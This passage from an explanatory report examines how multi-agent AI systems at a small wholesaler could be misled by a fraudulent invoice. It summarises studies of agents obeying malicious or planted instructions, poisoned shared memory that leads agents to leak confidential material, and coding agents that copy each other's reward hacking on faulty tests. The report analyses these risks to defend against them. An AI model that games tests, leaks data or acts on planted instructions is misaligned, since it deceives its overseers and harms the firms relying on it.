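GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in the browser tests under any arrangement, or 1.2% in the coding tests. Its highest browser figure was below Qwen3-VL's as a single agent, so the choice of model could matter more than the arrangement for this kind of misuse. Qwen3-VL is also newer than GPT-4o, so recency alone does not explain GPT-5.4's low figures, which Hagag and colleagues attribute to safety training. Gaps of one or two points in the table could easily be chance, particularly since a check found different results from the automatic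 scoring in 7% of the logs examined, which the researchers then corrected.

The desktop results add little evidence. GPT-4o completed at most 2% of the harmless desktop tasks, so its failure to complete harmful ones may reflect a lack of skill. GPT-5.4 completed between 22% and 50% of the harmless tasks in the tests of role division. It completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks alone and 15.9% with a single executor, but that is an increase from five tasks to seven out of 44.

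The main limitation in applying these experiments to the wholesaler is the type of attacker tested. A malicious user typed a harmful request, which at the wholesaler would correspond to a dishonest employee or someone who had taken over an employee's account. Hagag and colleagues did not test instructions hidden in outside documents, poisoned memory or a compromised agent. The altered invoice also contains much less that a model would refuse, since the firm wants to pay its suppliers. The payments agent sees only part of the task, as the specialists in the star did, but whether this makes invoice fraud more likely has not been measured.

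### Whether agents obey other agents more readily

Every link between agents would weaken a system if its models complied more readily with other agents than with people. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues reported such an effect in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (July 2025), after testing whether agents running on 18 models would install malicious software. Seventeen models did so when asked directly, 15 when prompted by a planted document, and all 18 when another agent passed on the request.

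The experiment does not isolate the effect of the sender being an agent, however. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable after one success in up to 18 attempts, so the results cannot separate occasional lapses from reliable compliance. They had also given the receiving agent the sole job of carrying out instructions from other agents, so it may have complied more because of its job than because of who sent them. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

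*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) offers a cleaner comparison and suggests the opposite. It tested 24 models with requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a promotion at a superior's expense, and with requests that shifted no power but that a cautious model might decline. Each request came in two versions, one from a human and one from a user claiming to be an AI agent, with as few other differences as possible.

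The models refused the AI agent more often, with the odds of refusal about twice as high for requests about power and 1.4 times as high for other requests. For requests about power, the difference was larger in more capable models. Martorell and colleagues measured only the first reply to a stated identity, with the models' reasoning switched off. They note that models might respond differently to an agent that acts through tools.

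Privacy may be an exception. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) describes models that disclose more personal data when the recipient is labelled as an agent. A likely cause is that the models were trained to be careful in conversations with humans, which included few examples of one agent writing to another. A model could thus be more suspicious of an agent than of a human who asks for help with a power grab, but less careful about giving the agent a customer's address.

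Agents can also comply too readily with people's requests. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. In one case, they disclosed 124 email records. Orchestrators can also choose helpers based on identity. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), they gave agents from their own model family a share of tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split.

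The evidence does not show that models generally obey agents more than people. Lupinacci and colleagues' result is still relevant to the wholesaler, because the wholesaler's payments agent has the same kind of job as the receiving agent in their study. The firm set up the payments agent to carry out tasks from the orchestrator, and refusing a routine transfer would normally count as a malfunction.

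### The argument that agents inherit old problems

Some security practitioners think attention to agents and their connections is misplaced. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, holds that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Parabellyx's *AI Agents Don't Create Your Security Problems. They Inherit Them* draws on the company's own security tests at financial, technology and healthcare organisations. The company accepts that prompt injection is a real problem but calls it a strategic error to build a firm's whole defence around the AI layer. Parabellyx sells security testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also has experience of real systems that most academic studies lack.

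Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) argues that established security principles still work for agents. An agent's access should not exceed its role, and a firm should know which agents it has, including those employees set up without approval.

The altered invoice fits this view well. Fraudsters sent false bank details to human clerks long before AI agents, and a clerk who could both approve an invoice and change the supplier's account would be a weakness in any office. Few of the relevant evaluations included a single agent for comparison, so the research does little to refute this view.

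Hagag and colleagues' browser experiment is the best evidence against the argument that the added risk comes from inherited access. GPT-4o completed harmful requests almost four times as often when they replaced one agent with two specialists. The requests, the model and the full set of tools stayed the same, so inherited access cannot explain the increase. The difference nearly vanished with GPT-5.4, so the argument is stronger for firms that use well-trained models, at least when the threat is a malicious user.

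A conventional access review of the wholesaler's system would probably object to the purchasing agent, because it can both approve invoices and edit supplier accounts, which an old accounting rule says to keep separate. The review would probably pass the mail reader, which can only create records and send mail. Only a review that also followed the connections between agents would find that the mail reader's summary can cause the purchasing agent to change where payments go.

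## What a trust boundary is

A trust boundary is a point where information or authority passes between parties that should not be trusted equally, so the crossing needs a check. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software designers, gives the example of the boundary between the public internet and a private network. Other examples are the boundaries between two programs on the same computer and between an ordinary program and the core of the operating system. A crossing may need authentication (confirming who the caller is), authorisation (deciding whether the caller may perform the requested action) and validation (checking the data before trusting it).

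The wholesaler's most visible trust boundary is where a supplier's email reaches the mail reader. A less visible one is where an invoice record leads the purchasing agent to change the supplier file. A stranger may have chosen the words in the record, and the supplier file determines where the firm's payments go.

Drawing a boundary on a diagram does not enforce it. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* contrasts the term with "security boundary", which at Microsoft has come to mean a trust boundary that the company has defended well for a long time. Microsoft dropped a planned boundary in Windows before release because members of its security team showed that nobody could defend it. A firm that finds a trust boundary in a supplier's diagram should ask what enforces it.

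### Perimeters, logins, role descriptions and judgement

A network perimeter, such as a firewall, is one trust boundary among many. The altered invoice crosses it legitimately because the firm wants mail from its suppliers, and all five agents are inside it. Shi and colleagues note that security engineers have often treated authorisation as a proxy for trust. The engineers expected a program to behave predictably inside the perimeter once it had logged in and received its permissions. This expectation fails for an agent because its next action depends on what it has just read.

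A login establishes identity, often only once. When the purchasing agent logs in to the supplier file to request a change, the login identifies the agent but does not show that a fraudster's email prompted the request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns about permissions that a system checks only at start-up. In one of its invented scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on used by a customer-support agent. The agent keeps using its old permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

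An agent's role description is the part of its instructions that sets out its job and its limits. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers against using such text as a security control or leaving authorisation checks to the model. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose instructions contain a daily transaction limit of $5,000. The wholesaler's €5,000 limit is enforced at a boundary if the payment software refuses larger transfers. If the limit appears only in the payments agent's instructions, it makes a large transfer less likely but does not block it.

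A model may catch a fraud by noticing a suspicious change of bank, and a firm should want one that does. But the model's judgement can't be the boundary, because it is based partly on text the attacker wrote. David C passes on a design rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. The wholesaler's purchasing agent reads a summary of a stranger's email. Under this rule, it could not edit the supplier file while working on that invoice, because a stranger has no right to edit it.

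### Hardy's confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy comes from an incident in which Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident about eleven years later.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer once named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

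Nobody had broken in. Hardy argues that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when Tymshare later gave the compiler the extra permission. Tymshare could not fix this by making the compiler refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler for each new one.

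The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer without permission to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

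The wholesaler's payments agent is in a similar position to the compiler. The firm gives it a bank key, but the account number may come from someone else. With the altered invoice, the agent uses the firm's authority to pay an account the fraudster chose, just as the compiler used its own permission on a file the customer named. The purchasing agent is a confused deputy one step earlier, when it changes the supplier file.

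A capability for the payments agent could be permission to pay one specific account, with the bank or payment software enforcing that limit. An invoice could then prompt a payment to that account but not to a new one. This would help only if the agents that read invoices could not create such permissions.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners apply Hardy's term to a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record every action under a trusted agent's identity.

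### Delivering, authorising and executing

One agent may fill several roles in a payment, which makes it easy to mistake permission to do one thing for permission to do another. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three boundaries: who may deliver a message, who may authorise an action, and who can execute it.

In the paper's example, a firm's official record shows a $100 expense claim as not approved, but an agent passes on a signed message saying it has been approved. Passing on the message does not give the agent the right to sign it. The firm requires signatures from any two of three designated parties, so an attacker must control at least two of them to produce a valid approval. Even then, no money moves until an agent requests the payment and the payment tool accepts the approval.

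| Boundary | The $100 claim | The wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | An agent passes on the approval message | The mail reader writes the invoice record and the orchestrator assigns the work |
| Authorisation | Two of three designated parties sign | The stock agent marks the goods as received and the purchasing agent marks the invoice as approved |
| Execution | An agent requests payment and the tool checks the signatures | The payments agent reads the marks and sends the transfer |

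In this design, the approval is a set of digital signatures, which Zhu and colleagues call a proof. The signatures apply to a particular claim and action for a limited time. Before paying, the tool checks that the proof matches the request, that it has not expired, and that enough different parties have signed. Ordinary program code performs these checks, so a persuasive message can't change the result.

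The wholesaler's marks are much weaker than this. They are entries in a shared record, and only the payments agent, a language model, checks them before paying. If the framework lets the mail reader write to every part of the record, it can enter an approval even though its job is to deliver information.

### The authority cut

Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of an approval rule by its authority cut, the size of the smallest set of signers whose approval is enough. If *Q* stands for any set of signers that the rule accepts for an action *x*, the authority cut is

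κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|,

where |*Q*| is the number of signers in the set. A rule that requires one signer has a cut of 1. A rule that accepts any two of three has a cut of 2, because every acceptable set contains at least two people. Adding exceptions can lower the cut. If a firm accepts either two employees or the owner alone, its cut is 1, however rarely the owner uses the exception.

Requiring two signers follows an old principle. If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes this principle from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973.

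The cut is the number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid approval of a false claim, but only under certain assumptions:

- Each signer's credentials are under separate control, and nobody can forge or share them.
- Honest signers do not sign false claims that lack support.
- Signers under the attacker's control can sign a false claim.
- The tool has no independent way to find out whether the claim is true.

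The tool can guarantee that every payment has a valid approval only if every payment goes through its check. If the payments agent can reach the bank by another route, the trust boundary offers no protection.

Shared credentials break the first assumption, and small firms can easily end up with them. Suppose the wholesaler accepts approval from any two of the owner, the office manager and the bookkeeper, so the rule has a cut of 2. But the owner set up all three accounts and keeps the passwords in one browser, so anyone who gets into that browser can use two of them to approve a payment. The tool accepts the two valid signatures, even though the attacker had to defeat only one person. In a firm with one employee, an approval rule can require two independent people only if someone outside the firm, such as an accountant, takes part.

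The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, because an attacker who steals a shared key can impersonate every agent that uses it. But the keys are still under shared control if one administrator account can read them all.

The altered invoice breaks the second assumption. Nobody has stolen the purchasing agent's key or taken over the agent, but it may approve a false account number because the summary offers an explanation. The fraudster would then not need to control any signers. The payment needs two marks, but only the purchasing agent's mark covers the account number. The stock agent checked a delivery and has no information about the bank account.

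### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick on invented tasks that involved protected actions, such as payments. Each task came in two versions, one where a key claim was true and one where it was false. The acting agent normally had the same information in both, so it could not tell them apart. The researchers separately recorded what the agent requested and what the tool carried out.

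One experiment gave each model 240 cases in which the claim was false and the proof of approval was invalid.

| Model | Agent requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The tool allowed no unauthorised actions, as expected, because the researchers had programmed it to reject every invalid proof. Without that check, Llama's agent would have carried out 130 unauthorised actions. After each of the 257 refusals across the models, the researchers gave the agent the correct official record, and it chose a safe next step every time. This shows that the models could use the correct record when given it, but not that they would have looked for it themselves.

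In another experiment, signed messages made agents more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Only Claude and Nemotron produced valid results, on 24 tasks. When the message carried both an authenticated identity and delegated authority, Claude requested the action on false claims 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33.3 to 37.5 points more often. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts. The experiment didn't test identity and authority separately, so it can't show which caused the increase.

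A later test with three models varied the information about the sender without granting any authority. Claude never requested the action. Llama requested it on 98.3% of false claims whether or not the message showed a verified identity. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero with a verified identity, but rose to 83.3% when the message contained irrelevant data in a similar format, so it is hard to attribute the fall to the identity itself.

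The path a message took sometimes had a large effect when the agents along the way could rewrite the message, but not when its wording stayed the same. Under one approval rule, the rate at which GPT-5.4 executed actions based on false claims was 33.3 points lower on one path than on another, while Llama's was 6.7 points higher. This matters to the wholesaler because the mail reader rewrites each covering message as a summary.

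A false claim with a valid approval can still pass the check. In a test that used only Llama, the tool carried out the false action whenever the attacker controlled enough signers and never otherwise. The researchers had left out Claude and Nemotron because both models failed preliminary behaviour tests, and they acknowledge that this may have excluded cautious models. The result confirms how the approval rule works but doesn't show how often other models would act on such a claim.

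In an earlier study with Claude and Nemotron, Claude requested the false action in 40% of cases when a rule required one signer and the attacker controlled that signer. Under a two-of-three rule, with the attacker controlling two signers, it did so in only 3.3% of cases. However, Claude also acted on just 0.8% of true claims under the two-of-three rule, so a payments agent this reluctant would rarely act on false claims but would also pay hardly any suppliers.

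Because these experiments used artificial tasks, they do not measure how often such failures occur in businesses. The researchers also tried to test all three boundaries together, but that test failed its validity checks, so the findings concern only separate parts of a system.

### The claimed trade-off between trust and security

Agents that trust each other may work together more smoothly but also disclose more information. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) call this the "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox" in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran 1,488 conversations in 19 scenarios, in which one agent held confidential information and another wanted its help. For instance, a project manager's agent might ask for a team's total cost, and the agent with the payroll data might send everyone's salary.

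The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high. They then measured how often its answers contained more sensitive information than the task allowed. The table gives these rates in percent for the AgentScope framework.

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5 | 34 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 12 | 42 | 50 |
| Qwen | 13 | 37 | 56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 22 | 71 |

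The framework also made a difference. At low trust, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12% of cases with AgentScope but in 38% with AutoGen.

Xu and colleagues also applied the two-key principle to information, splitting the sensitive information among several agents so that a minimum number had to cooperate to reconstruct it. Llama's rate fell from 71% to 38% at high trust but rose from 5% to 15% at low trust, an increase the researchers attribute to the extra messages that splitting required.

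The rise in disclosure with trust is to some extent built into the experiment. The scenarios set trust largely through the wording of the prompt, describing the agent as trusting a colleague either very much or not at all. The paper also defines higher trust partly as looser checks and more detailed answers, and an agent with looser checks will disclose more.

Some disclosures may also have been reasonable. In one scenario, a warehouse is on fire, and its manager can't move the gold out alone. Giving the door code to a trusted employee could be the right decision, but under the study's strictest standard, revealing any sensitive information counts as a failure.

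The evidence that trust makes agents more successful, the other half of the trade-off, is even weaker because the paper provides no separate measurement of success. For Llama, it reports task success of about 5% at low trust and 71% at high trust, exactly the same figures as for excessive disclosure, and the chart it cites for task success shows disclosure instead.

The study shows that a few words about another agent can change what a model reveals. It can't show that trust leads to false payments, because the agents had no tools, network access or lasting memory. A check in program code does not depend on such descriptions. Even if the wholesaler's orchestrator described the mail reader as completely reliable, the payment software would still block a transfer without the required approval.

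### Authentic, authorised and true

A message is authentic if it comes from the source it names. An action is authorised if everyone whose approval the firm's rules require has approved it. A claim is true if it matches the facts. The altered invoice could be authentic, and its payment authorised, even though it contains a false claim.

| Property | Question about the new bank account | Answer if a fraudster writes from the supplier's mailbox | What can settle it |
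|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Did the message come from the supplier's mail account? | Yes | Mail authentication |
| Authorised | Have the required agents or people approved the payment? | Yes, once the purchasing agent has marked the invoice | A policy check in program code |
| True | Has the supplier changed banks? | No | Confirmation from the supplier by another route |

Mail authentication can show that a message came from the supplier's account, but not that the supplier wrote it. Even a true claim doesn't authorise an agent to act on it. If the supplier really has changed banks and calls to say so, the payments agent should still wait for the firm's approval.

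Zhu and colleagues suggest combining a check of the source, an approval limited to the particular action and an independent check of the facts, though they did not test it. For the wholesaler, the independent check could be a phone call to the supplier. The number should come from somewhere the purchasing agent can't edit, since a fraudster who can change the bank account in the supplier file might be able to change the phone number too.

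## How failures spread from one agent to others

The altered invoice reached the bank because several agents in turn accepted an attacker's account number. Agents can also pass along a misread figure in the same way with no attacker involved, and two agents can fail together without either influencing the other. These cases can look alike in a log, but they need different fixes.

### Four ways for several agents to fail

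An honest mistake by one agent spreads when other agents act on it. Suppose the packaging supplier writes that it will move to a new bank in January, but the mail reader's summary states that it has already moved. The purchasing agent updates the supplier file, and the payments agent sends money to an account that is not open yet. The log would look the same as in the fraud, so someone would have to read the original message to find out whether to correct a record or report a theft.

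In the simplest case, an attacker takes over one agent, and its messages carry the attacker's instructions to the others. Lee and Tiwari demonstrated this in 2024 and called it "prompt infection", according to a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. An outsider can also influence several agents through an altered invoice. This is harder to recognise because the invoice needs no hidden instruction, so a search for a misbehaving agent could miss the problem.

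A cascade grows when each affected agent or record affects more than one other on average. If the firm pays ten invoices to the false account number in the supplier file, it loses more money, but the failure has not spread, and one correction to the file ends it. The failure would become a cascade if the purchasing agent also noted in shared memory that the firm accepts changes to bank details by email. The agent could then accept emailed changes to other suppliers' accounts, and each change would set a further precedent.

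In a common-cause failure, several agents go wrong for the same reason, such as a weakness in the model they all use. Suppose the wholesaler orders 200 cartons of cups, but the supplier delivers and invoices 200 sleeves, which are much smaller. The stock agent and the purchasing agent run on the same model, and both treat the two units as equivalent. The stock agent marks the goods as received, and the purchasing agent approves the invoice. A replay without the stock agent's mark would end in the same approval, so the first error did not cause the second, even though it appears to have done so. Cutting the connection between the agents would not help.

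### The arithmetic of eight steps

Suppose an invoice passes through eight steps, each of which goes right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.851.

About 15 invoices in 100 would go wrong, although every step looks reliable. Now add a reviewer that catches 80% of errors at each step and has them corrected. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and the overall result becomes

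0.996⁸ ≈ 0.968,

or about three faulty invoices in 100. A single reviewer at the end that rescued 80% of the faulty invoices would do about as well, since 0.851 + 0.8 × 0.149 ≈ 0.970.

With *n* steps, an error rate of *p* and a detection rate of *d*, the chance of success is (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this kind of calculation: errors are independent, one surviving error is enough to cause failure, and the detection rate stays about the same across subtasks. The formula also ignores correct invoices that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

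The 98% figure is itself hard to establish. Reid and colleagues point out that success across repeated trials often matters more than success under given conditions, and that it remains difficult to characterise how language models are unreliable. The wholesaler would learn little from a trial of 20 invoices, because a step that fails 5% of the time would get through it without an error more than a third of the time. Eight such steps would all succeed only 66% of the time.

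### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

The reviewer helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the worker. Suppose half of all errors are misreadings that the model makes consistently, such as confusing sleeves with cartons. A reviewer running on the same model misses all of these and catches 80% of the others, so it catches only 40% overall. The chance of a correct invoice is then 0.988⁸ ≈ 0.908, compared with 0.968 for the independent reviewer. If all errors were shared, the reviewer would catch none of them, and the chance of a correct invoice would return to 85%.

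Errors in a shared source can spread between agents even if the agents use different models. For example, a reviewer that reads only the mail reader's summary, and not the original email, cannot discover that the summary misstates the message.

Using a model from another vendor may help less than a firm expects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data and similar training methods could explain this. But the figures probably exaggerate the models' shared blind spots, because the study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcome. Even good forecasters would err in the same direction whenever an unlikely event happened.

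*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures similarity between models beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. It found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, particularly after training to follow instructions. The result predates the current generation of models, but it is a firm reason to test a second model on the first one's known errors before relying on it as an independent check.

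### Four channels between agents

A claim can pass through several channels before it leads to an action, and each channel can remove a reason to doubt it. At the wholesaler, the claim about a change of bank could spread as follows.

1. **Message.** The mail reader passes on the supplier's claim. The receiving agent finds it in its context window as the work of another agent in the same firm. Jing and colleagues place the start of the failure here, when a system trusts communication between agents by default.
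2. **Summary.** The claim that a sender says the supplier has changed banks becomes a statement that the supplier has changed banks. The new wording is shorter and drops the source.
3. **Shared memory.** An agent stores the statement in the supplier's notes. Weeks later, another agent reads it during a different task, when the original message is no longer in any context window.
4. **Delegation.** The orchestrator assigns a payment based on the stored statement. The payments agent receives a task and uses its authority to carry it out, so what began as a stranger's claim moves money.

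Yang and colleagues warn that a summary or handover can leave out information about origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a non-malicious example from a forecasting experiment, in which the later stages of a chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

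Shared memory also allows the delayed attacks that Chu found missing from benchmarks. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested one such attack on 29 model endpoints (versions of models that vendors offer online). In the first session, a planted document led the agent to store a false rule. Two unrelated sessions followed, with the conversation history wiped each time. In the fourth session, the agent received an ordinary email task, and Leong recorded whether it sent confidential material to an outsider.

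Seven endpoints did so in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more did so less often. Others, including most of Anthropic's larger models, did not store the rule. A model can store a rule without acting on it, so testing only one of these steps can mislead. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they sent hardly any email in those runs. When a follow-up task explicitly asked them to send an email, they leaked the material in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively.

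Most endpoints had only ten runs, too few to establish safety. An agent that leaked data a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten runs without a leak. The tools were simulated, and the document store was so small that the agents were almost certain to find the planted material, so the rates do not apply directly to businesses. Leong also did not show that a rule stored by one model affects a different model. The wholesaler's shared invoice records make such a transfer possible, but the experiment does not show how often it would happen.

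A false entry can also persist after it is deleted if agents have already copied it into summaries or plans. The firm then has to find those copies too, and Yang and colleagues note that the design of the memory determines whether the firm can trace them.

### Failure without an attacker

The standard taxonomy of non-malicious failures is MAST, published by Cemri and colleagues in 2025. Its dataset contains more than 1,600 traces, which are records of what agents did during a task. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, such as repeated steps and lost conversation history; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification; and inadequate checking of results, such as stopping too early or approving wrong work.

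A failure mode can be common without being the reason a task fails. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones, and it also showed the largest gap for the other two models. This suggests that the wholesaler would learn more from recording wrong approvals than from counting repeated steps.

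A later study reached a similar conclusion about agents that debate a question over several rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. Even among the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one mistake. The table shows how often some kinds of error appeared, in percent.

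| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Agreeing too early | 20 | 71 |
| Failure to recover or accept a correction | 37 | 94 |
| Persisting with a wrong framing | 8 | 60 |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but the groups differed in whether the agents recovered from them. Part of this difference is due to the definition of recovery, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer counts as a failure to recover. But the model that labelled the errors was not given the outcomes, and the result matches the finding on incorrect verification.

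The second round was often decisive because agents then saw each other's answers for the first time. After that, they made fewer reasoning errors but agreed prematurely more often, and a correct minority answer could disappear. Teams whose agents all used the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover, which would fit with the agents sharing blind spots.

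Increasing a team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, but giving agents access to search results cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. By analogy, the wholesaler might gain more from letting its purchasing agent consult the original invoice than from adding two reviewers that read the same summary. But the debates used open-weight models on exam-style questions and similar tasks, so these percentages do not predict an accounts department's error rate.

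MAST also assumes that the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers a taxonomy for agents that serve different parties and keep private information. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. New ones appear because serving one party loyally can mean failing the other. This would matter to the wholesaler once its purchasing agent began negotiating with a supplier's agent.

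### How cheating spread among coding agents

Bad behaviour can spread even when no agent receives a harmful instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to report the fault.

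When agents running on GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions that showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. A line stating that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to treat the accepted label as permission to cheat and to learn the method from the visible code.

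Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Without warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. This happened on only one of two programming problems. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

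The model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most experiments used only GPT-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Even without a planted example, 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

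For a firm with five agents, the small teams are more relevant than the networks. The wholesaler's shared invoice records also show past work marked as approved. If the purchasing agent approves an invoice despite a mismatched account number, it could treat that record as a precedent the next time it looks up how the firm handled such a case, even if no other agent had made the same mistake. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as each agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's.

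The 94% figure does not apply to the wholesaler, because its agents have different jobs, whereas Vaid's all worked on the same problem. The payments agent, for example, cannot copy a shortcut for comparing invoices. An honest agent at the wholesaler can also usually finish its task, which was impossible in the experiments. The firm could test its own model by showing it a few wrongly approved invoices and checking whether it approves a new one with the same fault. Leaving reversed approvals where agents can read them may also be risky, although Vaid did not test whether removing them stops the copying.

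### When agents correct each other

The connections that spread an error between agents can also carry a correction, and the outcome depends heavily on where the error starts. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a workflow an outdated notice about a data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, the error reached every agent, even in systems with a reviewer. It passed from one agent to the next in chains, reached all the workers in stars once the central agent had adopted it, and spread almost immediately in meshes.

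Their model expresses the early growth of an error with three quantities. The chance that an agent adopts an error from a neighbour in one round is β, and the chance that it drops the error again is δ. The third, ρ, measures how strongly the agents' connections feed back into one another. The error grows at first if

βρ > δ.

A star of five agents with two-way links has ρ = 2, and a full mesh of five has ρ = 4. An error would therefore grow unless agents were at least twice as likely to drop it as to adopt it from a neighbour in the wholesaler's star, or at least four times as likely in a mesh. A one-way chain has ρ = 0, so an error can reach the end but does not multiply. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to their experiments, δ was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever abandoned the error unprompted.

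This probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because the researchers placed the notice in the agent's system instructions, which models are trained to follow. Comparing where errors began is more informative. A central agent can keep a worker's mistake from spreading, but its own mistakes reach every other agent. In the two frameworks with a star layout, an error that began with the central agent reached 100% of the system, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

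*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent arrangements in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Arrangements where an orchestrator or other agents checked the work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis. Agents that worked separately and pooled their results made 4.6% more errors than a single agent.

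| Arrangement | Tasks completed (%) | Coordination failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | none possible |
| Separate agents, results pooled | 37.0 | 0 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 46.3 | 1.8 |
| Agents debating as peers | 47.7 | 3.2 |
| Orchestrator with workers and links between them | 45.2 | 12.4 |

Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks overall, because coordination used up part of the budget. Completion depended more on the type of task. Agents under an orchestrator completed 63.1% of the financial analysis tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because they could research separate questions in parallel. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, their success rate was 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. On common office tasks, which are closest to the wholesaler's, the difference was negligible (62.1% against 62.9%).

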